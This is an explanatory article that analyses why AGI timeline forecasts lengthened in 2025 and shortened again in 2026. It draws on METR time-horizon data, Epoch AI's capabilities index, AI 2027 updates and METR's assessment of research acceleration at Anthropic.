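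Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave two replies, which 80,000 Hours summarised in its February update. Ord had looked at what the best models cost when they came out, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, after 12 to 17 months, ten times as much thinking costs no more than the original amount did. Wiblin cites a steeper fall on ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass it in late 2024, and about $11 per question to get the same result a year later.

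Epoch also replied that Ord's figure of one-millionth was based on little data from early models such as o1 and o3. The figure might have been too pessimistic even for those models, and training methods have probably improved since.

Falling costs weaken the claim that long thinking will remain unaffordable, but they don't refute Ord's point that the first big increase was unusually easy. Wiblin himself doubted that this would slow AI down for long, because companies had always found something else to scale up when one method brought smaller returns. In early 2026 he saw no single successor to reasoning, but thought many smaller improvements in data, training and software were adding up.

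### METR's trials with experienced programmers

High scores would matter less for AGI dates if AI didn't help people do real work. METR tested whether it does in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

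Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had shortened them by 20%. People's impressions of how much AI helps them, including those of staff at AI companies, may therefore be unreliable.

The result was one of Lifland's reasons for giving a later date in July. It was relevant to AGI because many short timelines assume that AI will speed up AI research. Wiblin describes two older doubts about that assumption that got more attention as the mood changed. Writing software is only part of AI research, so faster programming may just leave researchers waiting for something else. Improvements also become harder to find, so a company may need more and more help from AI to keep up its pace. The AI Futures Project corrected its model for this second effect in December.

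METR's finding applied to a small group using early 2025 tools. People who have worked on a project for years also have less to gain from AI than newcomers. A larger follow-up began in August 2025, but METR reported in February 2026 that it had become hard to interpret. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld tasks they might have had to do without it, so the study probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. Even so, programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were also consistent with no effect.

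The original result still holds for early 2025, but the follow-up makes it a poor reason to expect AI to slow programmers down now. Many programmers refused to work without AI, which is evidence that they found it useful, though the first trial shows that they could be wrong about how much time it saves.

### Learning on the job and reliability

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he attributed models' limited usefulness mainly to a lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience.

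A language model doesn't build up skill on the job as a new employee does. The employee may be of little use at first, but learns from mistakes and feedback and knows how the job works after six months. Patel compared the model's situation to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, sending them away after the first mistake, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No one would learn to play, however good the notes were. He guessed that AI would not learn on the job as well as a person until about 2032.

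Companies can partly make up for this by letting a model keep notes or by training it in advance on the skills a job needs. In December, Patel replied that the advance training was a bad sign. If models were about to start learning like people, companies would have little reason to spend so much on teaching them to use web browsers and spreadsheets.

The large software projects that AI completed in 2026 show that a good deal of long, valuable work doesn't require continual learning if the AI can test its own results. This evidence doesn't cover jobs where much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Patel's argument still applies to those jobs, although his view changed in 2026.

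Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He argued that a system that works 90% of the time makes an impressive demonstration, but that going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. Karpathy had seen this with self-driving cars, which did well in test drives many years before the public could use them.

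Small error rates matter most in long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only 61% of jobs. At 99.9%, it will finish 95%. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes will also finish 95%. This is why software that is easy to check has been an exception to Karpathy's rule.

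His argument is still persuasive when the user needs near-certainty. In April 2026, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete half of all easily checked tasks that take people years. He expected it to reach a 90% success rate only on shorter tasks, which take people more like hours or days.

### How well the evidence explains the revisions

The best-known evidence came too late to explain most of the change on Metaculus, which had happened by June, before METR's trial and GPT-5 came out. Forecasters had some earlier reasons for doubt. Yue and colleagues had published in April, and Greenblatt noted in May that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 seemed only modestly better than models trained with much less computing power. But if those reasons moved Greenblatt's median by only about a year, it is hard to see why they would have moved the crowd's median by more than three years.

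By April 2026, Greenblatt had raised his estimated chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to 26%, close to the 25% he gave at the start of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had exceeded his expectations, and he had seen AI complete software projects he hadn't thought it could do yet. He also expected companies to scale up their training runs substantially.

A rational forecaster can move one way on one year's evidence and back on the next, so a return to the starting point doesn't prove that the August revision was a mistake. Some of Greenblatt's reasoning in August held up poorly, though. He had suspected that the faster progress of early 2025 was a one-off, and expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. He later estimated that they doubled about every three and a half months over 2025 as a whole. He had also greatly underestimated AI's advantage on checkable tasks.

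Other well-informed forecasters had similar trouble. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee reviewed forecasts made on 14 January 2026 and, after only a month, found those for software engineering "much too conservative".

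## The view that 2025 was a fluctuation around a steady shortening

Forecasters who gave later dates for AGI in 2025 soon found AI improving faster than they had expected, so the outlook may not have really changed that year. On this view, timelines have been shortening since 2020 because AI keeps improving at a fast and fairly regular pace, and in 2025 some prominent forecasts moved later for a while and then moved earlier again.

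On this view, the later dates could have been noise, the sort of small movement any repeated forecast shows. Or forecasters may have wrongly expected AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow down again. Both explanations require AI to have stayed on its trend throughout 2025.

### How small the lengthening was

The lengthening in 2025 was small compared with the shortening earlier in the decade. It undid about 14% of the shortening since January 2022 on Metaculus, 15% of Kokotajlo's since early 2020 and 12% of Lifland's since 2021. But the shortening was not steady. For both Kokotajlo and the Metaculus crowd, most of it came in a single burst well before 2025.

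Long-standing sceptics had also become much less sceptical. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner (2025) observes that industry leaders and traditional sceptics now expect human-level AI in three to 20 years. For contrast, Toner points to an 8,500-word post from 2016 that defended the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Forethought gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with a long timeline. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

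Toner's article came out in spring 2025 and describes a change over the previous decade, so it doesn't show that sceptics were moving earlier while Metaculus and Kokotajlo moved later. But it gives a sense of scale for the 2025 revisions, since a forecaster who moved from five years to eight was still well within what people had recently called a short timeline.

### Where GPT-5 fell on METR's trend

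The usual evidence that AI stayed on course is METR's record of time horizons. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR measures length as the average time taken by the people who succeeded. It runs each AI model on every task six times.

Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt noted that time horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

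| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

GPT-5 was the best model METR had tested, and its lead over Grok 4 equaled about six weeks of progress at the 2025 rate, or nine and a half weeks at the historical rate. But the table also shows how easy it was to misjudge the pace that year. From o3 to GPT-5, the time horizon doubled about every 200 days, close to the old rate. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the doubling time was 14 months, which looks like a stall, although METR called the new model an on-trend improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 came out a few days later, and the doubling time from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was only about 100 days.

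Each figure is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 was one to four and a half hours, according to tdko, a user of the online forum LessWrong. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20. Because the intervals are so wide, a single new model's result can hardly confirm or break a trend.

GPT-5 did count against one much faster forecast. On the steeper curve published with *AI 2027*, AI would reach a four-hour time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. tdko called this strong evidence against the curve, and later results supported that judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best figure METR had published by May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In August 2025, someone who had taken the steeper curve seriously therefore had a reason to move their forecast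 later, even though GPT-5 was on METR's ordinary trend.

### What time horizons leave uncertain

The doubling time is more reliable than any one model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

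An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that human completion times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured. If METR has overestimated how long those tasks take, progress in 2025 was slower than it looked. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of long tasks, but only to 31.

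Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This effect may have exaggerated progress in the years when the best models' time horizons were in that range. They had passed it by early 2025, so the effect is a weaker reason to doubt the growth since then.

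METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Performance varies widely between fields. The METR author estimates that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

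A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, draws on a wider range of tests. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from the scores, so that models tested on different benchmarks share a scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

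Epoch AI's scores help explain why GPT-5 disappointed people even though it was not a setback. GPT-5 scored 24 points above the original GPT-4, but OpenAI's o3-pro had already scored 23 points above it two months earlier. Users who compared GPT-5 with the model they had been using the week before saw a small improvement.

The index also rose more slowly in 2025 than in the period just before it. It rose 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o1 that December, then 12 points in the 11 months from o1 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That is well above the pace before 2024, but anyone who had extrapolated from the second half of 2024 would have expected a larger gain. Each score is uncertain by a few points, so the slowdown may be smaller or larger than this.

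Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checking which best predicted the later part. For three of four measures (the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined maths score), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The paper found no speed-up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, but the data for that measure covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

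The three measures that sped up rely heavily on maths and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and train models on them. A general index also has the problems of its benchmarks. Test scores can rank models without showing that the step from 130 to 140 is as big as the one from 140 to 150, so "twice as fast" is a safer claim about the index than about intelligence. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method identifies a single date when progress sped up, although a real acceleration might be gradual.

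### How forecasts made in 2025 turned out

Most of the forecasters' shorter-range predictions were not too optimistic, as they should have been if forecasters lengthened their timelines because AI was falling short. The optimistic forecasters Wiblin described had taken part in an AI Digest survey that asked 421 people around the end of 2024 for predictions about 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers with what happened.

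| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
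| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of these on which AI fell short of the forecast. The revenue forecasts were wrong partly because the survey gave OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling that figure would have given only $19 billion.

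These people had short timelines. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but that half predicted the year's results no better than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's benchmarks and disagree about AGI, because they differ on how much the benchmarks mean. It cites Lifland and Erdil as an example.

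Individual forecasters' results were more mixed. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, though not by much, and greatly underestimated revenue, which she predicted would be $17 billion.

Broader groups of experts underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader objected that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The next spring, LEAP's experts predicted that the time horizon at 80% success would reach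 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Mythos preview came within 20 minutes of that forecast before the survey closed.

Benjamin Todd, who shortened his timeline in 2025, also underestimated subsequent AI progress. In his October 2026 review, he recalls predicting as a LEAP panellist that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize stature by the end of 2027. Three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the two that missed had progress happening much too slowly. He thinks only his forecast of $225 billion in company revenue for 2026 may prove too high.

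Neither Todd's results nor LEAP's show that people were wrong to lengthen their AGI timelines. LEAP has no AGI dates from 2025, and Todd shortened his timeline. But it is hard to find a group whose predictions for 2025 were so optimistic that AI's performance alone would have forced it to lengthen its timelines by much.

### AI 2027's pace against the real one

*AI 2027* gave the critics a definite schedule to check. An early self-assessment put AI progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

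Kokotajlo and Lifland had both expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, so a grade of 65% does not mean their forecasts failed. In the scenario, AI passes human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implied about 39 months, or 70% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland's median of 2031 implied about 75 months, or 36%. Real progress was therefore close to what Kokotajlo had expected in April 2025 and much faster than what Lifland had. The comparison is rough, because a forecaster might expect the early stages to keep up with the scenario and the later ones to take far longer. Still, it fits both men's forecasting records, in which faults in their models lengthened their timelines more than disappointing AI progress did.

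Revenue has been higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion that month.

### Whether the later dates were noise or a mistake

Noise could account for small movements such as the four-month change on Metaculus within two weeks in October 2025. It is a poor explanation for a rise of 43 months, and a worse one for revisions that forecasters gave reasons for. When Lifland corrected a coding error, his new date reflected information that the old one lacked, regardless of how AI was progressing at the time. Greenblatt also gained new evidence when the surge he had thought possible didn't come.

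There is better evidence that forecasters wrongly expected progress to slow. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or give way to the older one, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Greenblatt expected time horizons to double every 170 days, and Kokotajlo doubted that companies could keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of companies' computing power.

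That slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, the same tenfold growth each year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025.

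| Doubling time after GPT-5 | Where the figure comes from | Time horizon by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run trend | 11 hours |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's expectation in August 2025 | 16 hours |
| 135 days | Trend during 2025, as of August | 26 hours |

The fastest of these trends came closest. The match may be partly luck, because METR changed its tasks in between and its old set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Cotra's median prediction in January 2026, 24 hours by the end of the year, also turned out to be close, though it soon looked too cautious.

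Expecting a slowdown was wrong, but it wasn't necessarily unreasonable. In August 2025 the faster trend was about a year old, and most of it could have come from the one-off jump that reasoning models brought. When two trends fit the data, a forecast between them is sensible. Many forecasters made the same error, but they were all watching the same few models, so their errors weren't independent and should count as little more than one.

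The explanation also doesn't account for why the dates moved later during 2025. Expecting progress to slow would have made forecasters' dates too late, but for the dates to move later, forecasters must have become more inclined to expect a slowdown as the year went on. Greenblatt did, after the surge failed to appear. Todd started out expecting half a slowdown and shortened his timeline anyway. There is no record of what the Metaculus crowd, whose median rose most before June, expected.

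### Whether AI became more useful as well

Someone could accept every benchmark result and still argue that timelines should have lengthened, because AI wasn't becoming useful as fast as its scores were rising. Patel made this case when remarking that models were becoming impressive at the rate optimists predicted but useful at the rate pessimists predicted. On the other side, AI companies' revenue was almost twice what even optimistic forecasters had predicted. Todd also notes that AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most of the panel had expected 4%. But revenue can grow because more people use a tool for the same simple jobs. AI had no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and neither Todd nor most other forecasters had expected any.

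Tests on real work show weaker AI performance than the trend lines do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

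The writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes the objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing time horizons estimated from Epoch's index with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google.

A fixed thirty-three-fold gap would delay AGI by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate, without changing the trend. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts imply. If that continues, a steady trend on benchmarks will be a poor guide to AGI. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, and it comes from a year after the forecasts in question.

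Other evidence suggests that newer models do help people more. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the kind of task on which AI does best, because speed is easy to measure. METR has also estimated that AI progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) describes this estimate as consistent with the companies' own reports.

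### Why a steady trend can still produce unsteady forecasts

Even if AI's abilities grew steadily in 2025, forecasts based on them may not have been steady or rational. If progress had matched what forecasters already expected, their dates should hardly have moved. A steadier trend therefore makes it harder to explain why the crowd median rose by more than three years and then fell back by three.

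A capability trend gives an AGI date only when combined with other assumptions. Suppose a forecaster in November 2026 thinks AI could automate coding once its time horizon reaches ten working years, or about 20,000 hours. Reaching that from 27 hours takes nine and a half doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would get there in September 2029. If the forecaster instead expects the pace to fall back to one doubling every seven months, the date becomes mid-2032. If they keep the faster pace but decide that a one-month time horizon is enough, it becomes September 2027.

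The forecast date can move by two or three years in either direction without any model getting better or worse, and the revisions in 2025 were about that size. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call it a huge weakness of this method that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The METR author adds that changing only the AI Futures Model's assumption about how quickly doublings speed up can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2050.

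## What the return to earlier dates in 2026 shows

The three explanations of the 2025 revisions imply different outcomes for 2026. If hype had made AGI dates too early and the revisions corrected them, the later dates should have lasted until solid evidence overturned them. If forecasters had been responding to evidence all along, their dates could have moved either way in 2026, but the forecasters should be able to say what evidence changed their minds. If 2025 was a temporary departure from a steady trend toward shorter timelines, dates should have returned to that trend.

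Forecast dates became earlier again in 2026. *AI 2027* is the best-documented case, because its April, August and November updates include reasons for the changes. The updates focus on different milestones. An Automated Coder could replace a company's programmers, and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could replace its researchers as well. TED-AI, the updates' version of AGI, would match top experts at virtually all cognitive work.

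| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

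### April: faster progress in coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier in April mainly because AI coding ability was improving faster than they had expected. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), time horizons grew faster on METR's enlarged set of tasks than on the original one, and new models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept up the quick pace that began in 2024. Both men had estimated that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Shortening the doubling time from five and a half months to four brings the end date forward by a year over eight doublings.

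Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If time horizons steadily double every four months, this change makes his forecast about six months earlier. The change is based on his impression of a single new model, so hype could have influenced it more easily than the doubling times, which are based on measurements.

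Coding agents were also selling fast. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave a little weight to the views of company researchers, who still expected automated AI research sooner than the two of them did.

Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, which undid a little over two-fifths of each man's lengthening.

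### August: new methods and little change

By August, Lifland and colleagues had two more methods for forecasting when an Automated Coder would arrive. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks the excess over 1 and assumes it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

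The second new method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index, so a forecaster can guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, convert that revenue to a score on the index, and work out when AI will reach that score.

Kokotajlo was struck that both methods gave nearly the same date as time horizons did, and became slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project admitted that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. A reader of the post also objected that if AI only multiplies what programmers do, a company with no programmers would still produce nothing, so uplift can't show that a company could manage without them.

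Both men's medians moved earlier by about half a year. Lifland's date was again later than the model's, partly because the model might contain unknown mistakes. The same adjustment had worked well for him in April 2025.

The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for delays such as government intervention, although some of the forecasters had not been allowing for them.

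Assuming no slowdown can make a forecast date earlier even if the forecaster has learned nothing new. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would certainly delay it past 2030. AGI then arrives by 2030 only in the 80% of cases without a slowdown, so the chance assuming no slowdown is 50/80, or 62.5%. Some of the change between April and August may have come from this. The much larger change in November did not, because the August forecasts already assumed no slowdown.

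### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November update was a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

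METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Epoch had found that progress across the industry was already unusually fast in that earlier period. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

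METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

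Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version.

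The published evidence is less clear. Depending on how METR analysed the scores, progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before. When it included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its scores showed, which would make the acceleration look too large. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

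### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This number follows from METR's figures. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and if AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, AI alone would bring the rate to about 1.7. The next table applies the same calculation to other values.

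| Progress compared with the earlier rate | Speed-up from AI if it caused 50% of the acceleration | Speed-up from AI if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The low end of METR's findings would not have been very surprising. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But a speed-up of 1.7 times was a great surprise, because even Kokotajlo's model, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of one that large by November 2026.

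The team then made several forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
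| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use Anthropic's data and two depend on what its staff say about their own productivity. The last method is also sensitive to how quickly the speed-up arrived. It gave a later date when the simulations also had to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most simulations that reach 1.7 by November.

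Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 shows what would follow if METR's central figures were right, but they may not be. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 and thinks METR's findings are ten times as likely if AI has had that effect as if it hasn't. The forecaster should then raise that chance to about 29%. To believe the speed-up is that large, the forecaster would need much stronger evidence or a reason to distrust the original 4%.

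The team's forecasters cited evidence besides METR's study. The 4% came from a model that they now thought was wrong, though they could not say exactly why. All of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

In August, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more. His August median for an Automated Coder, normally the earlier milestone, was January 2030, so his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher must have moved by at least two years in under three months. The extra time he had allowed for unknown mistakes made his forecast worse, because this time the model had underestimated the pace of progress.

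### Whether AI really caused the acceleration

Cotra calculates that AI would have to make researchers work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Progress comes partly from more training computation, so if only research gets faster, it has to speed up perhaps two and a half to three times to double the total. Cotra widens this range to between two and three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If experiments and researchers' work matter about equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in research, or four to nine times.

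Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that Anthropic's researchers would now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff reported a figure of about 12.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) finds such figures implausible. The figure of 12 came from informal polls in which staff responded with emoji. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues rather than go back to an older model, GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, but it somewhat understates how much AI helps because the researchers would still have had GPT-5.2.

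Tadepalli also suggests that Anthropic may have given researchers far more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause, but it did not rule out this explanation. A model by Greenblatt implies that if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, about a quarter of the acceleration METR measured. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy them more computing power, so the effects of higher productivity and more computing power may be hard to separate.

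Google DeepMind's progress also makes it harder to argue that help from in-house AI now decides which company is ahead. Its Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders in public tests in autumn 2026, even though its own figures for research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic.

These are good reasons to doubt the 1.7, but they don't affect most of the evidence of faster progress. Tadepalli's remaining objection is more directly about AGI. METR studied the automation of AI research, and a company could have excellent automated researchers but still lack the data to train AI for other kinds of expert work. Someone who thought in 2025 that a lack of data would delay AGI has learned little from METR about whether it will. The objection applies much more to the TED-AI forecast than to the Superhuman AI Researcher forecast.

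### Who else changed their minds

Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in 2025 that AGI wasn't right around the corner, made one of the biggest changes. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was probably "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He calls this superintelligence, but it is close to the *AI 2027* team's definition of TED-AI.

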